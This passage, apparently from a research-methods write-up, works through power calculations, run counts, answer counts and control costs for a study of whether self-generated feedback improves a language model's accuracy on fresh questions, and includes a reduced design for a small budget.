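SE is the standard error of the difference between the arms, m is the number of runs in each arm, and σ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs. V measures how much the difference between the arms varies from question to question. Under the same assumptions about solve rates, V = 0.0167 + 0.333 / K, where K is the total number of answers to each question in each arm.

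With 8 runs per arm, 300 fresh questions, 16 answers per question from each run, and a σ of 2 points, K is 128, so V is 0.0193 and the standard error is 1.3 points. A measured difference must exceed about 2.8 points to be significant. This threshold allows for the uncertainty of estimating the variation from only 16 runs. A true difference of 4 points would produce a significant result about 83% of the time. In the worked result, the 95% interval around the 4-point effect would run from roughly 1 to 7 points.

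The number of runs depends heavily on σ. The table still uses 300 questions and 16 answers per run. Its first and last rows use standard deviations from the Gemma self-training runs and the Greek reasoning runs discussed earlier.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm needed to detect 4 points |
|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 5 |
| 2.0 points | 8 |
| 4.4 points | 28 |

Adding test questions can't make up for too few runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and each arm has three runs, the standard error of the difference between two arms stays above 3.5 points however long the test is. A pilot can help estimate this variation, but it should include the random-reward control, because its results can vary more than those of the real loop.

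With 8 runs in each of the five trained arms, the full study takes 40 training runs. If the old and fresh tests have 300 questions each, the final checkpoints must produce 384,000 answers. Tracking which individual problems a model starts or stops solving would take even more data. Xu and colleagues' pilot with 112 problems found 24 such changes, but their comparison needed about 249 in each arm.

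### A version for a small budget

A developer with less money should drop arms before dropping repeated runs. The self-trained model, the random-reward control and the frozen control are enough to separate the effect of the feedback from drift and the general effects of training. Without the other-model and round-one arms, the developer can't claim that the answers had to be the model's own or that the later cycles helped.

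With three runs for each of the two trained arms, the study would need six training runs. If the model from each run answered 150 fresh questions 16 times each, the study would collect 14,400 answers. With a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, it could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points. It would detect a true difference of 4 points only about 30% of the time, so a nonsignificant result would be weak evidence that the feedback did nothing. The developer should publish the interval and the result of every run so that others can combine the study with later ones.

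Some controls cost very little. Xu and colleagues spent $27 on one frozen control and $282 on extra training seeds for an eight-billion-weight model with a small set of added weights. Three of their seven checks cost nothing because they only required reanalysing saved records.

If the developer can afford only one training run, the remaining money is best spent testing that run's checkpoint and the starting model on new questions. Under the same assumptions as before, about 185 questions with 16 answers each would usually detect a true 4-point gain. A 64-question audit like Hu and Tang's is cheaper but less precise. Either test can show that the checkpoint is better at new questions, but finding out whether the feedback made it better takes at least one more training run, with the rewards shuffled.
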